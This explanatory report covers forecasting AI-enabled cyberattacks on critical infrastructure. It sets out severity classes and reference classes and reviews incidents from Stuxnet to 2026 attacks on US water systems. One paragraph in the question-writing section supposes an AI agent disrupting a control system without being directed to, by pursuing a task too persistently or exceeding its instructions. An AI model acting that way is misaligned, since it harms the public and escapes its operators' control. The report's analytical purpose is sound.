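# Forecasting AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure from the incident record

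## What exactly is being forecast?

Forecasting AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure means estimating how likely someone is, within a stated period, to use artificial intelligence in a cyberattack that stops a pump, blacks out a town or halts a factory. Most cyberattacks steal data or money without disrupting physical operations. Governments and security firms have documented only a modest number that caused physical disruption, so small differences in definition can change forecasts a great deal.

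### Operational technology

Offices run on information technology (IT), such as email, billing and payroll. Power stations, waterworks and factories also depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, describes how a control loop works. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and sends a command to a valve, motor or breaker, which changes the process. The loop repeats every few milliseconds or minutes, while human operators watch on screens and adjust the targets. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. Dangerous processes often have a separate safety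 system, which brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit.

Known weaknesses in OT can stay open for a long time because plant engineers schedule outages days or weeks ahead, test each update first, and keep equipment for 10 to 15 years or longer. Office IT departments can usually reboot a machine or install an update the same week, and they keep equipment for three to five years.

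Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, divide an attack on a physical process into two stages. The first looks like ordinary espionage. The attacker gets into a network, keeps the access and collects documents about the plant. In the second, the attacker has to build something tailored to that plant and test it on similar equipment before using it. An intruder who can open a valve still needs to know what the valve does and how the safety system will respond. Assante and Lee therefore rate simply disrupting a control system as much easier than manipulating the process to produce a chosen effect.

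They add that an owner who connects controllers directly to the internet lets the attacker skip most of the espionage stage. They also add that a clumsy intruder can break equipment by accident, because searching for devices on an industrial network can make some of them fail. A physical effect therefore doesn't prove that anyone intended it.

### Which infrastructure is critical?

The US Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001 as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal agencies sort it into 16 sectors, including critical manufacturing and commercial facilities as well as energy and water. The European Union considers infrastructure critical if an essential service needs it, and each member state draws up its own list of critical operators. Roschier's *Critical Entities Resilience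 (CER) Directive*, a law firm's summary of the EU rules, gives eleven sectors, including food but not general manufacturing. Lists also change, as when the UK government added data centres in September 2024.

Even one country's list of critical infrastructure can change quickly and be compiled inconsistently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the US national database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations individually. Forecasters do better to name the sectors and countries they mean than to rely on the phrase "critical infrastructure".

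Attacks can be counted by campaign or by site. A campaign is one coordinated operation by one actor, and a site is one facility it affected. *Number of Cyber Incidents With a Physical Impact Down in 2025* (Peterson, 2026) revisits a widely repeated claim that the number of affected sites rose 146% in 2024. Three incidents, which hit 600, 200 and 156 sites, largely produced the rise. If each was a single campaign, together they count as three campaigns but 956 sites. For most forecasts the campaign is the better unit, since 600 sites that go down together reflect one decision to attack and one way in.

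### Two routes and four classes

An attacker can cause a physical effect by manipulating the controls, for instance by opening a dam's valve. An attacker can also cause one without touching the controls, by disabling office systems. The plant then stops because it cannot run without them or because its owner no longer trusts it to run safely. Reed (2023), writing for IBM, quotes the security firm Waterfall on these two reasons for shutdowns after attacks with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

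A physical-effect incident is a cyberattack that stopped, altered or damaged a physical process, whether through OT or by forcing a shutdown from the IT side. Waterfall's annual count includes both kinds. Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) argue in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* that owners care about lost production whichever computers the attacker hit. For example, some Russian meat plants stopped work in 2025 when attackers knocked out the national system for tracking animal products.

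Forecasters should still record the route each attack took. A shutdown from the IT side needs none of the plant-specific engineering that Assante and Lee describe, and criminals cause such shutdowns without particularly trying to. If AI makes office intrusions easier, these shutdowns could become more common while deliberate manipulation of turbines stays as rare as it is now.

Severity needs a scale too. The one below has four classes, and physical-effect incidents begin at class 2.

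| Class | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to OT without physical effect | An intruder reads a waterworks' pump settings for a month and changes nothing |
| 2 | A physical effect below class 3 | A pumping station stops for an hour and 2,000 people lose water |
| 3 | An essential service lost to at least 10,000 people for up to three days, or major equipment damage | 60,000 people lose electricity for five hours |
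| 4 | A longer loss at that scale, or deaths | 60,000 people have no heating for six days |

Suppose an attack closes a power plant for four days, but other plants make up the output and no customer loses power. The attack is class 2, because the three-day limit applies to how long customers lose service, not how long the plant is closed. If the attackers also wrecked a turbine, the attack would be class 3, even though no customer lost power.

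Suppose a fuel pipeline shuts for six days. Local stocks last for four, so 100,000 people cannot buy fuel for the last two days. If fuel counts as an essential service, this is class 3, because the public goes without fuel for two days rather than six.

Any threshold will produce some uncomfortable results. If 8,000 people lose their heating for two weeks in January and nobody dies, the case stays in class 2, below a five-hour power cut for 60,000. The remedy is to publish the number of people affected and the duration next to the class. A harder case is an attack that ruins the communication equipment at a group of wind farms while the turbines keep generating. No process has changed, so the class depends on whether the equipment counts as "major". Forecast questions that could depend on this should define "major" in advance by a replacement cost or repair time.

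EU rules judge the significance of a disruption by how many users it affects, how long it lasts and how large an area it covers. The four classes use the first two criteria. Peterson (2026), in *Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation*, presents a continuous score instead. Volunteers from the OT profession rate severity, reach and duration from 1 to 10, and the score is the product of the three divided by 100. An incident rated 10 for severity but 2 for both reach and duration scores only 0.4 out of 10. On this scale, the ransomware attack on the car maker Jaguar Land Rover scores 3.7 and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply scores 2.9. The classes reverse that order because a large blackout deprives people of an essential service and a closed car factory does not. The classes are therefore a poor guide to economic damage, but they are useful for forecasting because two people working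 separately from the same facts should usually choose the same class, which is less certain with volunteers' ratings.

### What makes an attack AI-enabled?

"AI-enabled" can mean three different things. In an AI-assisted attack, AI helped with the preparation, perhaps by writing a script or summarising a manual. In an AI-executed attack, AI carried out much of the operation itself. An AI-dependent attack would not have happened without AI.

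Assistance and execution describe what AI did in an attack, while dependence means the attack would not have happened without AI. An attack can be AI-assisted or AI-executed without being AI-dependent. For example, a skilled team that has carried out intrusions by hand for years may give most of the work to an AI agent to save time. That attack is AI-executed but not AI-dependent. A novice may need AI for only one script, but the attack is still AI-dependent if it could not have happened without that script.

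Investigators can sometimes establish that attackers used AI, from code left behind or the model provider's records, but they cannot observe what the same people would have done without it. Indirect evidence, such as the attackers' earlier skill and whether similar groups managed similar attacks before the tools existed, is seldom conclusive for a single attack. AI may also merely bring forward an attack that would otherwise have come two years later. For an annual forecast, it makes sense to ask whether the attack would have happened that year without AI.

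Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were 20 attacks a year before attackers had AI and 20 a year afterwards, 18 of them AI-assisted. News outlets would report a surge in AI attacks, but the infrastructure would be no less safe than before. If the total instead rose to 26 and nothing else had changed, AI would account for about six extra attacks, though nobody could identify which six. Uplift is the increase in attempts, or in their chance of success, that is due to AI. It is easier to look for in the total than in any one case.

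The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) draws a different line, based on whether harm occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and lists disruption of critical infrastructure among the harms. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses.

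*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against industrial controllers. The US agencies judged the activity to be reconnaissance and preparation, and reported no disruption. That activity is a hazard in OECD terms, and it is class 1 on the severity scale wherever the attackers got into a controller.

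The OECD's online monitor, on the other hand, classifies an intrusion at the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, as an incident. Its entry, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility*, gives the theft of data from IT systems as the reason. The attempt on the utility's OT failed, so the case does not even reach class 1. The explanation, which is AI-generated, also does not establish whether the hackers needed AI. OECD incidents are therefore harms in which AI played some part, and counting them does not show how many attacks had physical effects, let alone how many AI made possible.

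### Base rates, reference classes and calibration

A base rate is how often a defined kind of event has happened per year in a defined population. Forecasters calculate it from a set of past cases called the reference class, and choosing that class is often the most consequential step in the forecast. Ginter and colleagues counted 57 attacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, mostly in industry. With such attacks as the reference class, another one next year is close to certain. But a narrower class, cyberattacks that left at least 10,000 people without electricity, has no cases in most years.

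A forecaster can reasonably use either a broad or a narrow reference class. A broad class has plenty of cases, but many of them are factories with locked office computers, which reveal little about power grids. A narrow class is closer to the event of interest but may contain only a handful of cases. Either class also depends on what its compilers chose to include. Ginter and colleagues, for example, leave out hospitals and telephone networks, which US agencies count as critical infrastructure.

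Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten should happen. A single outcome proves little, since an event with a 5% chance will sometimes occur. For rare attacks, it takes many forecasts to tell a careful estimate from a lucky one.

### Rewriting a vague question

The question "Will AI be used to attack the grid next year?" leaves open which grid, what counts as an attack, how much AI is enough, and who decides. In each of the three precise versions below, the attack must take place in 2027, and a government agency must publicly confirm the stated facts by the end of 2028.

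1. Will attackers use AI in an attack on the IT or OT of any electricity company in the world, whether or not they succeed?
2. Will an AI-assisted cyberattack interrupt or alter the generation or delivery of electricity anywhere in the world (class 2 or above)?
3. Will a cyberattack leave at least 10,000 people in the United States without electricity (class 3 or 4), in a case where the attackers could not have managed it that year without AI?

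The probability of attempts alone should be near 100%, since the five US agencies already listed energy among the sectors most targeted by AI-assisted activity in August 2026. A physical effect somewhere in the world is much less certain, although a brief outage at one small hydroelectric plant would be enough. The American blackout is far less likely because several conditions must hold together. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the chance of such a blackout from any cyberattack is 2%, the chance that the attackers used AI is 80%, and the chance that they could not have caused it without AI is 10%, the result is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0016, or about one in 600. Requiring an agency to confirm that the attackers depended on AI would lower the figure further. People who give opposite answers to the vague question may therefore disagree only about what it means.

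All three versions assume a human attacker. An AI agent might also interfere with a control system when nobody told it to attack anything, for instance by pursuing another task too persistently. Perset and Aranda's definitions cover malfunctions and agentic systems, so the OECD would count any resulting disruption as an AI incident. Ginter and colleagues count only deliberate attacks and exclude errors and software failures, so the same event could be missing from their data.

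Harm from undirected AI agents needs a separate question, such as "In 2027, will an AI agent that no person directed to attack cause a physical effect of class 2 or above at an electricity company?" The question should also specify whether an agent that the company itself installed counts, since a mistake made within the access it was given is closer to an industrial accident than to a break-in. The base rate would also have to come from a different source, because the risk depends on how many agents are running, how much access their owners give them and how often they exceed their instructions, much more than on the number and motives of hostile groups.

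## What does the record of attacks with physical effects show?

Criminals seeking money carry out most of the cyberattacks that stop physical work, and most of their victims are factories, food companies and transport firms. Deliberate attacks on electricity, water or heating are much rarer. Both kinds appear in the same annual totals.

### The broad count

Waterfall, which sells industrial security equipment, compiles its annual count with ICS STRIVE, a public repository of incidents. Ginter and colleagues count an attack only if it meets five conditions. It must be deliberate and have physical consequences, such as lost production, damaged equipment or injuries. Stolen data and the cost of cleaning up computers do not qualify. The victim must be in manufacturing, building automation, heavy industry, transport or critical industrial infrastructure. The information must be public, and the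 researchers must agree with high confidence that the case fits.

The number of recorded attacks with physical effects fell from 76 in 2024 to 57 in 2025. Waterfall Security's *2024 Threat Report* (2024) gives 68 for 2023, and the usual figure for 2022 is 57, the same as in 2025. From 2022 to 2024, the number of affected sites rose much faster than the number of attacks. It went from more than 150 in 2022, according to Reed, to 412 in 2023 and 1,015 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *OT systems are strategic targets in global power struggles*.

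The list of cases for 2025 attributes 24 of the 57 attacks to ransomware gangs, 11 to activists and three to states. The attackers in the other 19 are unknown. Ginter and colleagues think most of those were also ransomware, because activists usually boast about their attacks and state attacks are still infrequent. If all 19 were ransomware, criminals carried out three-quarters of the attacks. The 14 attacks attributed to activists and states were twice as many as in 2024, and five of them had a clear link to Russia's war in Ukraine.

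The count gives equal weight to events of very different severity. It includes the closure of Jaguar Land Rover's factories for up to five weeks, which cost the British economy an estimated $2.5 billion. It also includes pedestrian crossings in Silicon Valley that played joke political recordings, and a Canadian airport where two flights left late after intruders took over the loudspeakers. Another entry is the grounding of a container ship in the Red Sea because of false satellite positioning signals, which many people would not call a cyberattack.

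Transport had 14 cases, as did the assembly of products such as cars and laptops. Food and drink had 12, and paper and printing had seven. Oil and gas, water, electric power, and metals and mining had seven combined. Only three of the 57 cases involved water or electricity: a Norwegian dam, a small hydroelectric plant at Tczew in Poland, and a Canadian utility where intruders tampered with the water pressure. Activists carried out all three through equipment that anyone could reach from the internet, and no public report suggests that 10,000 people lost a service in any of them. A forecaster interested in power cuts therefore has only one loosely relevant case from 2025, the Tczew plant.

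### Why did the total fall in 2025?

The total fell by 25% even though deliberate disruption by activists and states increased. If activist and state attacks doubled to 14, there were about seven in 2024, which leaves roughly 69 criminal or unexplained cases that year. In 2025 there were 43 such cases, a fall of more than a third.

Ginter and colleagues offer three explanations for the drop in ransomware cases. Some gangs have stopped encrypting their victims' computers and only threaten to publish stolen files, which gives a factory less reason to stop production. A major supplier of criminal services disappeared in mid-2025, and other suppliers spent months competing for its customers. Arrests and sanctions may also have deterred some attackers.

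Other data partly fit this explanation. German operators of critical infrastructure must report serious attacks to the government. In the industries that Waterfall tracks, their reports rose by 40% and then 52% in successive years, but by only 6% in the year to mid-2025. Microsoft found that ransomware attacks reaching the encryption stage grew by 7%, after growing by 102% the year before. Both series kept rising, though more slowly, so on their own they don't account for a drop of more than a third. In *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, Ginter says that he is speculating. He also allows that companies may be disclosing less, which would mean that part of the drop reflects less reporting rather than fewer attacks.

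The research team found no convincing evidence that better defences were responsible, and it expects ransomware to resume growing at 30% to 60% a year in 2026 and 2027. Whatever the explanation, it concerns the business conditions of criminal gangs and has little bearing on whether a government will order an attack on a substation.

### Sabotage from Stuxnet to Triton

Stuxnet is the earliest well-documented case of software destroying industrial equipment. Researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Most researchers attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.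 The security firm Symantec found signs that work on an early version had begun by November 2005, about four years before the main damage. The controllers at Natanz had no internet connection, so the attackers needed someone to carry the software into the plant. They also needed exact knowledge of the machinery. The damage puts the case in class 3, although the public lost no services.

The attack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors on 23 December 2015 was the first cyberattack that investigators publicly confirmed as the cause of a blackout. The intruders had entered the companies' office networks at least six months earlier. On the day of the attack, they took over the operators' workstations and opened breakers at substations while the staff watched. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The companies restored power by sending crews to close the breakers by hand,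 and they ran parts of their networks manually for months afterwards. In 2020 US prosecutors charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with this attack and others. Security researchers call the officers' unit Sandworm.

Sandworm returned on 17 December 2016 with software that could send commands to breakers by itself. It shut down one transmission substation near Kyiv, leaving about a fifth of the city's electricity demand unmet for roughly an hour. The security firm Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment so that restoring power might physically damage the grid, but this attempt failed. Although the attackers had spent months inside the network and written specialised software, the blackout was shorter and smaller than the one they had caused by hand a year earlier. Both blackouts are class 3.

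The 2017 Triton attack worries safety engineers more than any other case. The attackers got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and their changes triggered two emergency shutdowns, which led the plant's owner to discover them. The US Justice Department later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. Investigators' reports date the first entry into the company's office network to 2014. Triton's effects were only class 2, because the safety system stopped the plant and nobody was hurt. A forecaster should still record separately that the attackers were changing the one system whose failure could have killed people.

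### Ukraine during the full-scale war

In April 2022, six weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian defenders and the security firm ESET found Industroyer2, a new version of the 2016 software. Sandworm had set it to cut power from high-voltage substations on the evening of 8 April. A Ukrainian deputy energy minister said that about two million people would have lost electricity. The intruders had been in the power company's network since February at the latest. Ukraine officially says the defenders stopped the attack in time, which would make it class 1. However, according to an earlier Ukrainian government document that reached the press, nine substations were temporarily switched off. Officials called that document preliminary, but if it was right, the attack belongs at least in class 2.

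Sandworm did succeed on 10 October 2022. According to the security firm Mandiant, which investigated, the group tripped breakers through the victim's own control software and caused an unplanned power outage. Russia fired missiles at infrastructure across the country the same day. The intrusion had begun by June, and Mandiant estimated that the part of the attack aimed at the control system might have taken as little as two months to develop. Nobody has published the location or the number of people affected, so the case could be class 2 or class 3. The missiles did far more damage to the electricity supply than the intrusion did, so it is hard to say what the cyberattack added.

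In January 2024, an attack on a municipal heating company in Lviv left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos reported that the attackers had sent commands to the company's controllers, which then took false measurements and stopped heating the water properly. The attackers may have entered nine months earlier through an internet-facing router. Dragos did not say who was responsible, though some of the connections came from Moscow. The buildings almost certainly house more than 10,000 people, so the attack is class 3. Of the confirmed sabotage cases, it deprived the public of a service for the longest time.

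### Attacks in the rest of Europe

On 7 April 2025, someone opened a valve at the Risevatnet dam in Norway by getting past the weak password on a web-accessible control panel. Ginter and colleagues record that an extra 497 litres of water a second flowed out for four hours, into a river that can carry 20,000 litres a second. Nobody was in danger, but the incident is still class 2 because the attackers altered a physical process. At Tczew in August 2025, intruders changed settings until the turbine and generator stopped.

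Newsday reports that Norwegian authorities linked the dam attack to Russia. It also reports that Danish officials described a 2024 attack on a water company that left some houses without water, and that Swedish officials blamed a pro-Russian group for a 2025 attack on a heating plant. Such groups may act on a government's orders, with its approval, or out of sympathy with it. Ginter and colleagues therefore count activists and states together, since both aim to cause physical effects and ransomware gangs mostly do not.

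A more serious attack hit Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025. Russian attackers broke into more than 30 wind and solar sites, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They had gained access months earlier, and on the day of the attack they erased or corrupted the software inside devices that monitor and control the generating sites. This left an undisclosed number of the devices unable to start, but electricity and heat kept flowing. Poland's computer emergency team calculated that the national grid would have coped even if all the affected wind and solar sites had stopped at once.

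Ginter and colleagues classed the case as a near miss and left it out of their count of 57. On the severity scale it is class 1, unless the ruined devices count as major equipment, which would make it class 3. Ginter and colleagues could not establish whether the owners could repair the devices or had to replace them. Dragos attributes the attack to a group it calls ELECTRUM, which it also blames for the Kyiv blackout of 2016, while Polish investigators saw signs of a different Russian group. Both link the attack to Russia, and Newsday quotes Poland's conclusion that the hackers were "directly linked to the Russian services".

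### What happened to the lights in Caracas?

Parts of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026, while US forces were capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said afterwards that the lights had gone off because of "a certain expertise that we have", and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed US Cyber Command among the organisations that supported the raid. Press reports citing unnamed American officials explicitly described a cyberattack on the power supply.

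That is good evidence that the United States took some action against the power supply, but weaker evidence of how it did so. American aircraft bombed targets around the city that night, Venezuelan officials reported damage to electrical installations, and no government or independent investigator has published a technical account. A cyber role is plausible. Ginter and colleagues report that the US military used a cyberattack in June 2025 to stop Iran from launching missiles at American aircraft. But for now the case should be left out of a base rate, or counted with a probability attached. If a cyberattack is confirmed, the case would probably be class 3, and the attacker would be a country that most forecasts of attacks on infrastructure consider only as a victim.

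### Colonial Pipeline

The best-known American case is the May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. A criminal group called DarkSide encrypted the company's office computers but did not manipulate the pipeline's controls. The company chose to shut down the pipeline to keep the infection from spreading to them, and restarted it five days later. The group had got in about a week before the shutdown, using a leaked password for an old remote-access account. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

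Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran dry. Some stayed empty for days after the pipeline reopened. The Colonial attack is class 3 if fuel is an essential service. It might be class 4 if a town where half the filling stations are empty counts as having lost its fuel supply.

Criminals with a week of access and no knowledge of pipelines affected daily life more than most of the state operations described above. They seem not to have intended this, since DarkSide said publicly that it aimed to make money and not to create problems for society. A forecast based only on sabotage would miss this kind of event, while one based on the Waterfall total would mostly cover milder versions of it.

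### The 2026 campaign against American water systems

CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies tie to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, had attacked American waterworks before. Starting in November 2023, it broke into at least 75 controllers from an Israeli manufacturer and put a hostile message on their screens. Some of the controllers stopped working, but the group's main aim was to display the message.

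The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 7 April the FBI and five other US bodies issued an urgent warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026, AA26-097A). They wrote that a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting controllers in local government, water and energy since at least March, and they thought the war had probably prompted the escalation. They did not say how many victims there were, but wrote that the activity had caused operational disruption and financial loss "in a few cases".

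An update on 22 July reported that, at one victim, the attackers had replaced a controller's program with a version that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The agencies also found that changes to programs had disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so a process could become dangerous without the operators noticing. They reported no injuries. The Triton attackers in 2017 needed years of access and specialised software to interfere with safety functions, whereas these attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software on controllers that their owners had left open to the internet. The comparison has limits, because a small controller at a waterworks is much simpler than a petrochemical safety system.

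Five days later a larger wave began. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice that the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency published on 30 July, reports incidents at water companies in at least seven states since 27 July. The attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of controllers, which locked the operators out. Some victims lost pressure in their pipes and some had flooding. On the same day the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) reported sustained manual operation and boil-water notices, which tell residents to boil tap water before drinking it because untreated groundwater can seep into pipes when the pressure drops.

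Lyngaas (2026) reports in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that officials were already describing the attacks as coordinated. By 4 August, Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* was citing a news report of attacks in at least 12 states. Water companies generally reacted quickly. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* says their staff isolated the affected systems and prevented major risks to public health.

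### How many water systems did the attackers physically affect?

In late August, CISA gave the first official total. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes the agency as saying it had seen activity in July "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector, often controllers attached directly to a cellular modem. News outlets soon reported this as a count of utilities, as in SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. But a utility can own several exposed systems, and CISA's statement does not establish how many of the systems the attackers got into or how many stopped working.

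The published figures describe different things:

- More than 100 systems were targets in July.
- At least 30 community water utilities were victims of the coordinated attack, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*.
- An unpublished number of utilities switched to manual operation or told residents to boil their water.
- An unpublished number had low pressure or flooding.

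The share of targets that suffered a physical effect is therefore unknown. According to the FBI and EPA notice, the result depended partly on whether a controller only monitored equipment or also ran it, and on whether staff could take over by hand. A case is class 1 if operators lost their screens but the pumps kept running as before, and class 2 if it caused low pressure or flooding. A boil-water notice is harder to classify, because the water still arrives but isn't safe to drink untreated. If that counts as losing an essential service, one notice covering a town of 10,000 would raise the whole campaign to class 3.

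Even the largest figure is small compared with the number of possible targets. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that the United States has 152,000 public water systems. If each of the hundred targets belonged to a different system, the attackers went after about one in 1,500. That is a low risk for a local water manager in any given month. For a national forecast, though, the campaign suggests that a hostile group can cause a physical effect on at least one American water system when it decides to.

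### Who was responsible, and how long did they prepare?

US agencies attribute the activity in the April advisory to a group affiliated with Iran. They mention CyberAv3ngers only as the group behind similar earlier attacks. The 30 July notice about the water companies contains no attribution. Tenable noted in early August that attribution was waiting for a federal investigation, although the timing closely matched the Iranian activity. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still described attribution as uncertain on 27 August.

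The technical evidence is mixed on whether the July attacks are linked to the earlier ones. The July attackers mostly locked operators out, while the earlier ones rewrote programs, and the controllers were different models. But all of the July controllers came from a manufacturer that the earlier attackers had also targeted, and at least one July victim found altered programs at several sites.

On 30 November Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, published an investigation that names CyberAv3ngers. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) summarises it and attributes the tampering at US water utilities to the group. Over 18 months the group built up and rotated more than 65 rented servers in Europe, fitted with commercial engineering software. It had controlled at least one of them since January 2024, more than two years before the April advisory.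 In November 2025 nine of the servers probed 16 organisations in one coordinated sweep. Between March and June 2026 the group equipped one workstation to communicate with a new family of industrial equipment roughly every month. The FBI's dates broadly agree with this, as it traces some of the group's servers back to January 2025.

Most of this preparation took place on machines the group rented, so despite the headline it was not pre-positioning in the sense of keeping access to a victim's network. This makes warning harder, because a utility can search its own network for an intruder but will usually see nothing of a server in another country before the attack begins. Unit 42 also found that the group needed no custom malware. The group spent its long preparation on reaching many kinds of controller, whereas the makers of Stuxnet had spent years on one plant.

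*Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) describes a shift since 2023 from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging ones that serve safety functions. The evidence that an Iranian group carried out the spring activity is strong. The same group is the most likely culprit for the July wave, but the public attribution comes from security researchers and journalists, so a careful analyst would record it as probable. The spring activity and the July wave count as a single campaign if one group carried out both, and as two otherwise. AI may have played a part, but none of the effects described here depends on it.

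### A British power plant

A power plant in the United Kingdom also shut down for four days in July 2026. The public learned of it only on 22 August, when the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran were responsible. The British government replied that the incident affected "a small-scale energy generator" and never put the wider system at risk (Irish Times, 2026). Two days after the Telegraph's report, the government briefed the heads of energy companies on protecting their equipment (Reuters, *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*).

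The government's statement confirms an incident at a small generator. The four days and the link to Iran come from newspapers and their sources. Iran had a possible motive, because Britain had allowed the United States to launch what it called defensive operations against Iran from British bases. Unit 42 also lists British water and energy organisations among the targets of CyberAv3ngers. These facts don't prove who attacked this plant. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) presents the British shutdown and the American water attacks as parts of one wave, which may be right.

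The case is class 2 because no customer is known to have lost power. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* points out that a large plant could not have gone offline unnoticed for a month. Small generators are numerous, and their shutdowns are easier to miss.

### The cases compared

The table gives the date of each attack or of its main effects. "Preparation" means the time from the first known entry or development work to the attack.

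| Case | Actor | Preparation | Physical effect | Duration | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | United States and Israel (unacknowledged) | About 4 years | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced | Months | 3 |
| Ukrainian distributors, December 2015 | Sandworm (Russia) | At least 6 months | 225,000 customers without power | Up to 6 hours | 3 |
| Kyiv substation, December 2016 | Sandworm | Months | A fifth of the city's demand unmet | About 1 hour | 3 |
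| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Russian state institute | About 3 years | Two emergency shutdowns of a plant | Unclear | 2 |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | DarkSide (criminal) | About 1 week | Pipeline shut, filling stations empty | 5 days (pipeline) | 3 or 4 |
| Industroyer2, Ukraine, April 2022 | Sandworm | At least 6 weeks | None officially confirmed | None | 1 |
| Ukrainian power company, October 2022 | Sandworm | About 4 months | Power outage of unknown extent | Unpublished | 2 or 3 |
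| Lviv heating, January 2024 | Unattributed, Russia suspected | About 9 months | 600 apartment buildings without heat | Almost 2 days | 3 |
| Norwegian dam, April 2025 | Pro-Russian hackers | Probably little | Extra water released | 4 hours | 2 |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Russia | Months | Control devices disabled, supply unaffected | None | 1 or 3 |
| Caracas, January 2026 | United States, if a cyberattack | Unknown | Power cut, cyber role unproven | Uncertain | Not classed |
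| US water systems, March–July 2026 | Iranian-affiliated group (probable for July) | About 18 months | Low pressure, flooding, boil-water notices | Unpublished | 2, possibly 3 |
| UK generator, July 2026 | Iran-linked, according to the press | Unknown | Plant shut | 4 days | 2 |

No confirmed case of deliberate sabotage in the table reached class 4, and none is known to have killed anyone. Where the public lost a service and the duration is known, the service returned within two days, largely because people could operate the equipment manually. Ukrainian crews closed breakers by hand in 2015, and American water companies ran their pumps manually in 2026. This protection weakens when companies cut the staff who can operate equipment manually, or automate so fully that no manual method remains. Some Russian meat plants had no manual method to fall back on in 2025.

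The complex operations took a long time to prepare. Stuxnet and Triton took years, and most of the Ukrainian attacks took four to nine months. Sandworm appears to have become faster between 2015 and 2022, but three or four cases are too few to establish a trend, and the war gave it more reason to hurry. If preparation times shorten further, some of the change may be due to practice rather than AI.

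The attackers in Norway and at Tczew needed little more than a device that its owner had left open to the internet. The campaign against American water systems combined this kind of access with long preparation, and it hit many victims but mostly did limited damage. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups because outside contractors had installed them. An attacker who has learned to disrupt one of these sites can try the same method on the contractor's other customers.

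## How complete and reliable is the record?

The record omits attacks that never became public and includes some famous events that probably weren't attacks. These errors don't cancel out, because the missing cases are mostly minor or industrial, while the false alarms include two of the best-known American water incidents.

### Attacks that stay out of the record

Ginter and colleagues call their count "certain to be an underestimate". Their rules exclude some attacks, and they miss others because they cannot access reports in certain languages or regions. They also think many attacks in censored war zones go unreported.

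Victims often have little reason to disclose attacks. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) says that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, although separate rules cover listed companies and some sectors. CISA can keep voluntary reports from private companies confidential, so the government may know about attacks that are not on any public list.

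An attack that stops a pump is easier to hide than one that blacks out a city. The July 2026 shutdown of a small British generator, for example, did not become public until late August. The record of class 3 and 4 events is therefore probably much more complete than the record of milder ones, at least in countries with a free press. Even so, people who notice a blackout don't necessarily learn that hackers caused it.

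Secret government operations are harder to allow for. The attacker classifies the operation, and the victim may not recognise it or may not want to admit it. This is partly why hackers' role in the Caracas blackout is still unclear. Ginter and colleagues add that states tend to use the cheapest method that will work, so they can probably do more than their past attacks show.

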